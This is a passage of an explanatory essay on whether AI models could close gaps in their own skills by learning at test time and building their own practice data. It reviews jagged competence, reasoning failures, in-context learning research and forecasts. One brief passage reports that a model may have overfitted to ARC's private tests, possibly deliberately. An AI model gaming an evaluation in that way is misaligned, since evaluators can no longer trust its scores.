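# Whether AI models could close gaps in their own skills by learning at test time and gathering their own training data

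## The argument, and what a model would have to do

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, computer code and commands for other software. Their skills are uneven. A model that writes working programs may repeatedly lose at tic-tac-toe, and a model may describe the right method for a puzzle but not use it when attempting the puzzle. A gap is a task, or a family of tasks, that a model fails even though its other abilities suggest it should succeed.

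At present, the company that built the model closes gaps of this kind, usually in a later release. Several researchers and forecasters have considered whether a model in use could instead detect its own weaknesses, gather or generate material to practise on, and learn from it, with no engineer choosing the task. If this works for most gaps, what models cannot do today is poor evidence of what they will be unable to do next year. If it works only where engineers have already done the preparatory work, it mainly saves some labour.

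### How a model gets its skills

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. The first stage of training is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write this kind of learning from observation as a search for the weights

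$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $x_{\text{in}}$ the visible part of an example, $x_{\text{tar}}$ the hidden part, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. Nobody lists the skills to learn. Whatever helps to predict text, from grammar to arithmetic, comes along with the prediction.

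Developers then shape this broad ability. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers that experts have written. In reinforcement learning the model produces whole attempts of its own, called rollouts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The judge may be a person. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, it is an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a known answer to a mathematics problem. The general term for anything that judges whether an attempt succeeded is a verifier. Formally, reinforcement learning raises the expected reward

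$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule by which a model with weights $\theta$ picks each next step, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward that the rollout earns. For a mathematics problem the reward typically stays at zero until the final answer and is then one or zero. A rollout of many thousand tokens therefore yields very little information about which step went right, which is one reason why RLVR needs so many rollouts.

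People choose what models learn from throughout training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He also quotes the blogger Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and worked answers. Dupoux and colleagues say that AI developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts.

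### Why the weights stay fixed after release

Once the model is released, this training stops. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, gives two reasons why models don't keep training. First, new training tends to overwrite what earlier training stored. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago. Second, a model that updated itself on every conversation would be easy to corrupt. Hostile users could teach it racism, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training.

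Safety testing is another reason to keep a model's weights fixed, since test results apply only to the weights that were tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, raises a similar concern about the methods developers use to make models behave well, many of which assume a single, unchanging base model. Convenience probably matters too, since a provider can process many customers' requests together if they all use the same weights.

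Test-time learning covers any improvement that a model gains while in use, whether through context, notes or weights. Thinking longer about one problem does not count, because nothing carries over to the next problem. In in-context learning, a model does a task better because of examples or information in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and its weights do not change. Software around the model can also save notes and load them later. Customers can sometimes pay for LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

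### Why the skills are uneven

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the pattern as "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error that users find hard to tell apart beforehand. Its main field evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI tools to management consultants. The tools substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

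One explanation for the gaps in models' skills is what their training covered. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues run a competition built on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different hidden rule. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they argue that AI reasoning systems, as of 2025, could reliably automate a task if the pretraining text covered the relevant knowledge and the task gave feedback that a program could check. They say human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge in the same way, and they trace talk of "jagged intelligence" to AI's dependence on it. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, gives a similar explanation based on the stages of training. He says pretraining gives models a general but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives them deep ability in narrow skills that developers pick by hand before release.

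Coverage may not fully explain a model's gaps. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines a task with two known layers, in which layer A computes five sums from a board of records and layer B is the task the network learns. Learning B gave the network a patchy version of A, and this patchiness explained some but not all of its failures on B. A network might not compute the sums exactly, even if researchers can read them out from it. It could also compute them but fail to pass them on to the final prediction, or lose them during further training. Findings from this small, controlled task may not carry over to large language models, but they suggest that one visible failure can have several causes, and that practice that fixes one cause may do nothing for another.

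### A catalogue of surprising failures

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, collected reasoning failures from his own use of chatbots and from other people's reports. In one example, models had to solve a sliding-tile puzzle by finding the smallest number of moves that would bring six named tiles on a three-by-three grid into a target arrangement. Claude Sonnet 3.7, in its extended thinking mode, made a tile vanish and reappear, and its corrected answer still contained an illegal move. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a tile diagonally. GPT-4.5 also presented a solution of 30 moves as the minimum.

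The true minimum is 15 moves. Each tile needs at least as many moves as its horizontal plus vertical distance to the target. For the six tiles these distances are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 15, and a legal 15-move solution exists. The models also had the method. When Sotala asked Claude in the abstract how to solve such a puzzle before giving it the tiles, Claude wrote and ran a search program and found the 15-move solution.

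His second case comes from another user, who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe in one long chat. The user kept using the same trick, a fork that threatens two lines at once, and urged the model more and more strongly to try something new. The model tried moves seemingly at random, including mirror images of moves that had already lost, and in the last game it conceded when it was one move from winning. It did not improve even though its earlier losses were in its context window.

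Sotala also asked Claude to write a character of two or three years old, after a discussion of how such a child would think and behave. The child Claude wrote had far too much insight into its own mind. In a fresh chat, he asked Claude to judge the character's age from the same text, and its estimates ranged from four to seven. When he asked Claude to rewrite the passage with a younger child, it did so without trouble.

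Sotala grants that a little training would fix every failure on his list. But he thinks a model with such wide training should already manage these tasks, and that the failures reveal a weakness in generalising that will recur on whatever tasks nobody has trained it to do. He writes that a future model that passed all his tests would provide "zero evidence" of an ability to reach artificial general intelligence.

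The evidence is a handful of informal conversations, with no count of how often each model succeeded. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations behind those on sale in October 2026. In the discussion under the post, readers found that o1, o3 and o4-mini could solve the tile puzzle, o1 and o3 by writing a search program. GPT-5's thinking mode later blocked the fork, although plain GPT-5 still lost in the usual way. These improvements came from OpenAI releasing better models, or models with better tools, rather than from test-time learning. This supports the concession that developers can remove such gaps, but leaves open whether a model could do so itself.

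Sotala also became less confident that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, would leave the overall picture unchanged. After the discussion, he lowered his probability from about 70% to "something like 30% at most", because he thought developers could train general habits of checking, such as asking whether anything in a draft contradicts what came before. Claude had often recognised its mistakes once he pointed them out, so a model that prompted itself to look for mistakes might catch most of them.

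His central claim is harder to test. Someone will always be able to find another odd failure, so fixing the known ones cannot refute it. Sotala says he would change his mind if larger models again brought the steady gains in generalisation that earlier increases in size did. One commenter in the discussion replies that people generalise badly too, since students who learn a puzzle often fail to apply the lesson once the names and appearance change. In the commenter's view, people cope because they keep learning, by noticing, practising and remembering. Another reply extends this to AI, suggesting that a system with many weaknesses could still be formidable if it were good at finding the domains in which it is weak and building the datasets and training environments to learn them.

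### The argument in six premises

That last reply is the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it needs six things to be true of a gap.

1. **Training can remove the gap.** Some available form of practice would give the model the skill. Where this is false, practice produces a stock of memorised cases, and only a different kind of model would help.

2. **The model can detect the gap.** It has to register that it is failing and work out what kind of task it is failing at. In the tic-tac-toe games the losses were plain and the pattern behind them went unused. Where detection fails, a person has to point the gap out, and gaps that nobody reports stay open.

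3. **The model can get suitable data.** When a model chooses, finds, generates or collects by its own actions the data that it will train on, this is agentic data acquisition. Without it the model has a diagnosis and nothing to practise with.

4. **The model can tell right attempts from wrong ones.** For the tile puzzle a short program can check every move. For the toddler the only judge at hand is another reader, perhaps the same model in a fresh chat. An unreliable verifier is worse than a missing one, because training then strengthens the mistakes.

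5. **The model can absorb the skill and keep it.** If it cannot absorb the skill, the practice is wasted. If the skill lives only in the context window, it goes when the session ends. And if new weights push out old abilities, closing one gap opens another.

6. **The cost is bearable.** The whole procedure has to be worth its price in computing, compared with waiting for the next release or paying a person. Otherwise it remains possible and nobody uses it.

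If all six conditions hold for a given gap, the model can close it without its developer, though it may still rely on other people, such as a user who says that a draft reads badly or a manager who approves the result. If they hold for most gaps, the argument's strong conclusion follows, which is that the unevenness of current models is temporary and can be removed without new theory.

The strong conclusion is demanding because all six premises must hold for the same gap. If each premise held for 90% of gaps, independently of the others, all six would hold together for only about half of them ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). At 80% each, the figure falls to 26%. But the premises are surely not independent, since a task with an automatic check is usually also one for which practice material is easy to generate. Successes would therefore tend to cluster. A model that trained itself wherever it could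 might get better at programming and mathematics but not at writing toddler characters, which would make its skills more uneven than before, at least for a time.

Specialists in continual learning, the study of how a system can learn new skills in sequence without losing old ones, set similar requirements. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn new things without overwriting what it already knows. According to the article, nobody had yet demonstrated this.

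### Three grades of success

Whether a gap has closed depends on how widely one looks. The lowest grade of success is passing the test items: the model now solves the particular tile puzzle that it used to fail. The middle grade is mastering the task family, so that it solves fresh arrangements, other grid sizes and puzzles with different names on the tiles. The highest is improving on related tasks. Practice on tiles would then help with other problems that require keeping track of where things are, such as remembering in a story that a character left an object in the pocket of a jacket she has since taken off. (That is another failure in the catalogue.)

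These grades are easy to confuse in experiments. Sotala quotes 2024 work by Xie and colleagues on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie and others always tell the truth. After fine-tuning, the models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but struggled with slight variations of them. Yet the same fine-tuning consistently improved their performance on puzzles outside the training set. The models were both memorising and learning, so a high score on practised items doesn't show how much of each took place.

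Keeping test items secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it may not stop overfitting. Chollet and colleagues use private puzzles for official ARC scores, yet they believe models now overfit in a new way, because the private puzzles closely resemble the public practice puzzles, on which models train heavily. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's own colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers cannot tell how much such familiarity raised the scores or whether it was deliberate. A model that makes its own practice data could overfit in the same way. It may generate tasks very like the ones it failed, train on them, and then pass a test that closely resembles both.

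The grades also show where the disagreement with Sotala lies. He accepts that training can produce mastery of a task family but doubts that the benefit spreads beyond it. The argument in six premises could hold even if he is right, because it needs only a procedure that can master nearly any family, one at a time. The procedure would then be general, even if each skill it produced were narrow.

François Chollet has long made nearly the same distinction. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a set of notes on his 2024 interview with Patel, he distinguishes skill at particular tasks from intelligence, which is the ability to master an unfamiliar task quickly and from very little data. On this view, no stock of ready-made skills can be enough, because the world keeps producing new situations. A self-training model that needed a million practice problems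 to close each gap would meet the six premises but not his definition of intelligence.

### Is learning on the job the bottleneck?

Patel has argued since mid-2025 that it is. In a June essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he had spent over a hundred hours on small AI tools for his own production work, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, but the low rating bothered him less than the fact that it never rose. He argued that a human editor notices small things and improves over months, whereas a model's user can only rewrite its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner.

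The same essay considers whether a smarter model could train itself by taking high-level feedback and devising its own practice problems, perhaps a whole environment to rehearse in. Patel thought this "just sounds really hard" and doubted it would carry over to different kinds of task. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the essay and gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. In his scenario, which requires no sudden invention, developers add another round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work, and a clumsy early version gives way to better ones. He expects progress to speed up because AI systems will by then be doing much of the research, so his forecast also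 assumes that automated programmers arrive first.

In another reply under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a commenter disputes the diagnosis. The commenter suggests that people on the job mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but the commenter sees these as differences of degree that are shrinking. For Patel's transcripts, fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and the AI could run the training itself. On this view, the argument depends mostly on premises four and six.

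By December, Patel was citing the developers' own behaviour as evidence. He asked why companies would spend so much on training models in advance to use particular programs if models were about to learn on the job. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. When this came up at a dinner, an AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel agrees, but argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job contains a hundred such small judgements, so a separate training pipeline for each would never pay. This objection concerns the cost of pipelines that people build, and it is much weaker if a model can build them cheaply. Patel also grants that teaching a common skill once and copying it to everyone is efficient. He expected human-level learning on the job to arrive gradually and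 to take another five to ten years.

People at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have sounded less worried. Transformer quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both presumably knew of unpublished work, but they also work for a company that gains from optimism, and the article includes no data to support either remark. Douglas and another Anthropic researcher, Trenton Bricken, had also told Patel that learning on the job might not be needed. They argued that even if progress in AI stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. In that case, developers would keep closing the gaps in models' skills themselves.

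Others expect ordinary progress to make the question less clear-cut. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* forecasts more modestly that in 2026 and 2027, better use of notes and longer context windows will be quite useful without any breakthrough.

Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, takes this possibility seriously, since new employees often need six months to become productive and a large enough context window might hold those six months. He objects partly because context uses so much memory. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, he calculates that each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, while the weights store about 0.075 bits per token of pretraining text, about 35 million times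 less. He also thinks that compressing experience into the weights is what produces understanding, and that what a model learns in a session is wasted unless it ends up in the weights.

Patel's preferred remedy is self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without certain information the way it does when that information is in its context. He also proposes a more speculative remedy he calls dreaming, in which the model would use large amounts of computing to write practice environments that imitate a particular user's work, and would then train in them. This closely resembles the self-built practice loop that he found implausible in June 2025. He now sketches a version of learning on the job for the end of 2027, in which an AI works beside someone for a week, receives a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs up transfers what it learned into the base model. He expects each round to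 improve skills next to the ones it practised, but he assumes this highest grade of success without offering evidence for it. He also leaves open whether training on checkable tasks generalises far enough to make all this unnecessary, and much depends on which tasks allow practice at scale.

Nesov's distinction matters for judging any product that carries the label. A system might adapt to a new workplace only at the shallow level that pretraining gives, by picking up names, habits and preferences. Such a system would be commercially valuable, but its deep skills would stay as developers had left them. Remembering preferences for six months, for example, would not have taught o1 to see the fork. Nesov thinks the step that would change this is automated RLVR, in which AIs apply that training to themselves to add new skills.

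Dupoux and colleagues doubt that extending present designs will produce an autonomous learner. They argue that such a learner has to find and filter its own data, adjust its training recipe and measure the results, all of which engineering teams now do. They propose combining a system that learns by observing (System A) with one that learns by acting (System B), under a controller (System M) that monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty and decides when to explore, plan or train. They would fix the controller's basic rules in advance, as evolution does for animals, and they describe the design as a blueprint that needs substantial further work. The six premises do not require this architecture if an ordinary language model, with suitable software around it, can do the controller's job. As the proposal describes it, much of that job is deciding what to learn and when to stop,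 which is separate from learning itself.

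## Learning from examples in the context window

In-context learning needs no training run and takes effect at once, so it is the cheapest way for a model in use to close a gap. Suppose a prompt contains twenty customer complaints, each filed under one of a company's own categories, followed by a complaint with no category. A good model will usually file the last one as the company would. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) writes this as drawing an answer from

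$$y_{\text{test}} \sim P_{\text{LM}}\big(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where each $x_i$ is an example input with its answer $y_i$, $x_{\text{test}}$ is the new case, and $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that the model, with its weights fixed, assigns to each possible answer. Researchers often call the examples shots, so a few-shot prompt contains a few of them.

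### How a prompt changes the answer

Take the prompt "glass → verre, bread → pain, water →". The model first turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, fixed weights compute three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the last arrow with the keys of the tokens up to that point. It then adds a mixture of their values to the arrow's own vector, with more from the tokens that match best:

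$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. This operation is called attention. After the last layer, the model converts the arrow's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the prompt contains the two pairs, that vector reflects a pattern of English before an arrow and French after it, which makes "eau" the likely continuation. Without the pairs, the model could just as well continue "water →" with "ice" or "steam".

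The weights that produce queries, keys and values are the same for every prompt. A prompt changes only the activations, the vectors passing through the network, which disappear when the session ends. Olsson and colleagues traced some in-context learning to induction heads, circuits that complete a pattern by finding an earlier appearance of the current token and copying what followed it.

A line of algebra shows why the result can look like training. If the context adds a vector $\delta$ to the input $a$ of a layer with weights $W$, then

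$$W(a + \delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\Big)\, a$$

so the layer gives the output it would have given with no context and slightly different weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analyse in-context learning through implicit dynamics of this sort. The equivalent change is different for every token and every prompt, and nothing stores it.

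### Recognising a task or learning one

Two accounts compete to explain what the examples do. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model uses them to work out which of the tasks from its pretraining it is facing. It starts with a prior over tasks $t$, favours the tasks that fit the examples, and averages their answers:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid \text{examples})$$

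In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels were possible. Wies, Levine and Shashua reached a similar view mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in context, and they concluded that learning in context is mostly identifying the task.

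Examples may also help a model recall its training data, which could account for some apparent learning on public benchmarks. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that adding examples to a prompt usually surfaced more memorised training data, and that most of this effect came from the example inputs, even without labels. Where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with memorisation.

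On the other account, the activations run something like a learning algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed how attention could do this for linear regression, the task of predicting a number $y$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. Start with all the regression weights at zero and take one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on the squared error over $K$ examples. With step size $\eta$, the prediction for a new input is

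$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

This has the same form as attention without the exponentials. The new input acts as the query, the example inputs act as the keys, and their answers act as the values. One attention layer can therefore carry out one training step, and a stack of layers can carry out several.

The construction shows what attention can do but leaves open what trained models do. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested this by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on examples of linear functions. The trained networks learned unseen linear functions from examples in a prompt about as well as least squares, the best standard method. Other transformers did the same for decision trees and small neural networks.

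Examples that only select a known task can bring out a skill that the model has but isn't using, such as the search method that Claude could describe before it encountered Sotala's tiles, but they cannot supply a skill that the model didn't gain in pretraining. Ordinary language benchmarks give little evidence of whether a model is learning a new task or selecting a known one, because their contents may have leaked into the training data. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) therefore proposes invented tasks that distinguish matching a new pattern from using or overriding a memorised association.

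### How varied the pretraining has to be

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) built a setting in which both accounts make exact predictions. They trained small transformers only on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y = w^{\top}x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and it predicts each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. The researchers pretrained the model only on $M$ randomly drawn vectors, then tested it on new ones.

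A perfect recogniser would assume that $w$ is one of the $M$ familiar vectors. It would average them, giving most weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)\top} x_j)^2\big)}\; w^{(i)}$$

A perfect learner would assume that $w$ could be any vector drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. Its best method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards small values:

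$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the examples so far. This formula makes no use of the list of pretraining tasks.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the recogniser, close to optimal on familiar tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The most informative test was to add training data without adding tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data made the model more like the recogniser. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising the list would have given a better training score. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the model solved new tasks as well as ridge regression did, although each vector appeared in roughly 3,900 training sequences, often enough for the model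 to specialise.

The threshold rose from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks when the vectors grew from 8 to 32 numbers, a modest rise given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with their length. For a smaller network, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

So the same kind of network can recognise tasks or learn them, depending on what it trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured diversity differently and also found that a specialised solution gave way to a more general one as diversity increased. But every "new" task that Raventós and colleagues tested was still a linear function of the same number of inputs, so their result shows mastery of a task family, the middle grade of success.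 Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that in-context learning weakened when they moved regression problems much further from those in training.

More variety may not help with everything, either. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that pretraining distributions with many rare, extreme cases make task selection more robust but hurt generalisation, especially when examples are few. Nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so a developer cannot use the regression threshold to work out whether a given language model has crossed its own threshold.

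### What more examples buy

Early few-shot prompts held only a handful of examples, partly because context windows were short. In 2024, researchers at Google put hundreds or thousands into the much longer window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores were higher than with a few-shot prompt in all eleven areas they tested. The model gained 36.4 points at tracking whether a running count in a string of 20 digits is odd or even, using 8,192 examples. It gained 18.2 points on sentiment classification with 2,048 examples, 15 points on a logistics planning task with 800, and 9.2 points on graduate-level science questions with 125. These figures come from a single model that Google has long since replaced, but they show that examples can keep helping well past the first few.

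Rising scores are a weaker standard than the one in learning theory. Suppose a learner $f$ has seen examples drawn with some distribution $P$, and let $c(x)$ be the right answer for $x$. On the definition that de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, adopts, the learner must, with high probability, keep the error

$$\text{error}(f, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x \in E} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x) \neq c(x)]$$

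below a set limit on a test set $E$ drawn with any other distribution $Q$. De Wynter tested this on nine tasks made of symbols and short strings. They included finding the pattern abcabb in a string, judging whether one string is another reversed, and checking a path through a maze. Four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) saw between 0 and 100 examples and made 1.89 million predictions each. Five per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had truly learned a task could score at most 95%.

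Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100. The models also became more alike with more examples. Prompts with random words as instructions did nearly as well as the others once they contained enough examples, so by then the models were learning from the examples rather than the instructions. The order of the examples also mattered little, although *Compositional Exemplars* notes that few-shot results can range from near chance to state of the art depending on which examples the prompt contains.

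In-context learning has gaps of its own, because scores were uneven across similar tasks. The models' average score peaked at 94% on pattern matching and 61% on reversal. Models could correctly check a vending machine's final balance a little over 80% of the time, but they computed it correctly only 16% of the time, and more examples barely improved their ability to compute it.

De Wynter also compared accuracy on test cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples with accuracy on four sets increasingly far from it. Accuracy fell with distance, most steeply when the prompt asked for written-out reasoning, and De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but not robust. However, the average losses look modest for a result described as "not robust". For most pairings of model and prompt style, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five test sets was about one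 point, and the largest was four, for GPT-4o with written-out reasoning. The differences between related tasks are much larger and seem the more solid finding. The study did not include reasoning models, which De Wynter expects to do better while keeping some of the same weaknesses.

### Learning new rules from documents

Much of what a newcomer to a job has to learn is in manuals, rulebooks and records. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from this kind of material. Experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context. One context sets out the law of an invented country, another gives the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and others contain new game rules or experimental measurements. The experts made things up, altered real material or chose obscure and very recent sources, so that pretraining would be of little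 use. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

With the context, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows the percentage solved by five of them.

| Model | Overall | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Finding laws in data, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
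| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

These figures date from February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Newer models aren't always better at this skill, though, as GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

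Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer fails if it misses any of them. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 17% of tasks ($0.9^{16.6} \approx 0.17$), which is also the average score. The requirements are not independent, so this estimate is rough, but a model could score low and still have learned most of a document.

In one failed task, Gemini 3 Pro met two of four requirements. A user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a function that would skip the safety checks. The supplied manual contains no such function, and the model correctly refused to use it. But the alternative workflow it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or its destination.

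Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could contain several. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers involved ignoring something in the context, and at least 60% involved misapplying something. Stronger models tended to ignore less, but they misapplied about as much as weaker ones. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on applying legal and regulatory texts, while most solved less than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. The category with the lowest average, 11.8%, required models to infer a law from data or reason inside a simulated environment. A model that could close gaps by reading would still need another way to learn skills that nobody has written down as rules.

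The failures occur even when models have nearly all the information they need. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the origin of 17,502 specification items, the requirements a correct solution must meet, and found 95.5% of them in the task or its context, with 71.6% stated outright. Twelve existing methods for helping models use a context gave only limited gains over pasting in the whole text. Better ways of presenting the context may therefore help less than training models to read new material closely.

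### Context compared with fine-tuning

If context is unreliable, an alternative is to train the model on the same material. Researchers compared the two methods in 2025 using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote small sets of made-up facts, many with nonsense words, so that the model couldn't already know them. They either put a whole set in the context window or fine-tuned the model on it, then asked questions whose answers had to be inferred from the text. For example, a model given "trillips are taller than zax" should be able to infer that zax are shorter than trillips.

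With the same data, models did better on average when the examples were in the context window than when they were fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuned models often fail at plain reversals. After training on "A is B", they may be unable to say what B is. They also missed simple deductions that the model could make when the facts were in its context window. Fine-tuning did better in some conditions, and could manage reversals when these were part of a larger body of connected facts. On a smaller model, Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, in which a model combines two facts to reach a third. In-context learning also scored much lower on one reversal test when nonsense replaced the familiar celebrity names.

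Combining in-context learning with fine-tuning did better still. The researchers asked a model to read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation on both sizes of model. The experiment covers only one family of models and no reasoning models. But it is an early form of a loop in which a model makes its own training data, and a first step towards moving what a model learns in context into its weights.

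Fine-tuning does better in other comparisons. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* used artificial languages with exact rules and checked whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning was better on strings like those in the training data, and the two methods were equal on strings from a different distribution. In-context results varied widely between models, but fine-tuning results did not. The comparisons probably disagree because having facts in the context window helps a model draw conclusions from them, while learning the statistics of a language takes repeated updates to the weights.

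Pretraining also affects whether models generalise by rule from information in context. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, networks trained only on artificial stimuli generalised by rule from information in their weights, but mostly compared new cases with individual examples when the information was in context. Models trained on natural language used rules in context much more, especially the larger ones. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* adds that in-context learning preserves rich internal representations of the inputs, which may give later inferences more information to use.

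### What a token of context costs

Material in the context also takes up memory. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens at every step, the software keeps them in a cache. Patel's figures for Llama 3 70B in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* follow from the model's design. It has 80 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

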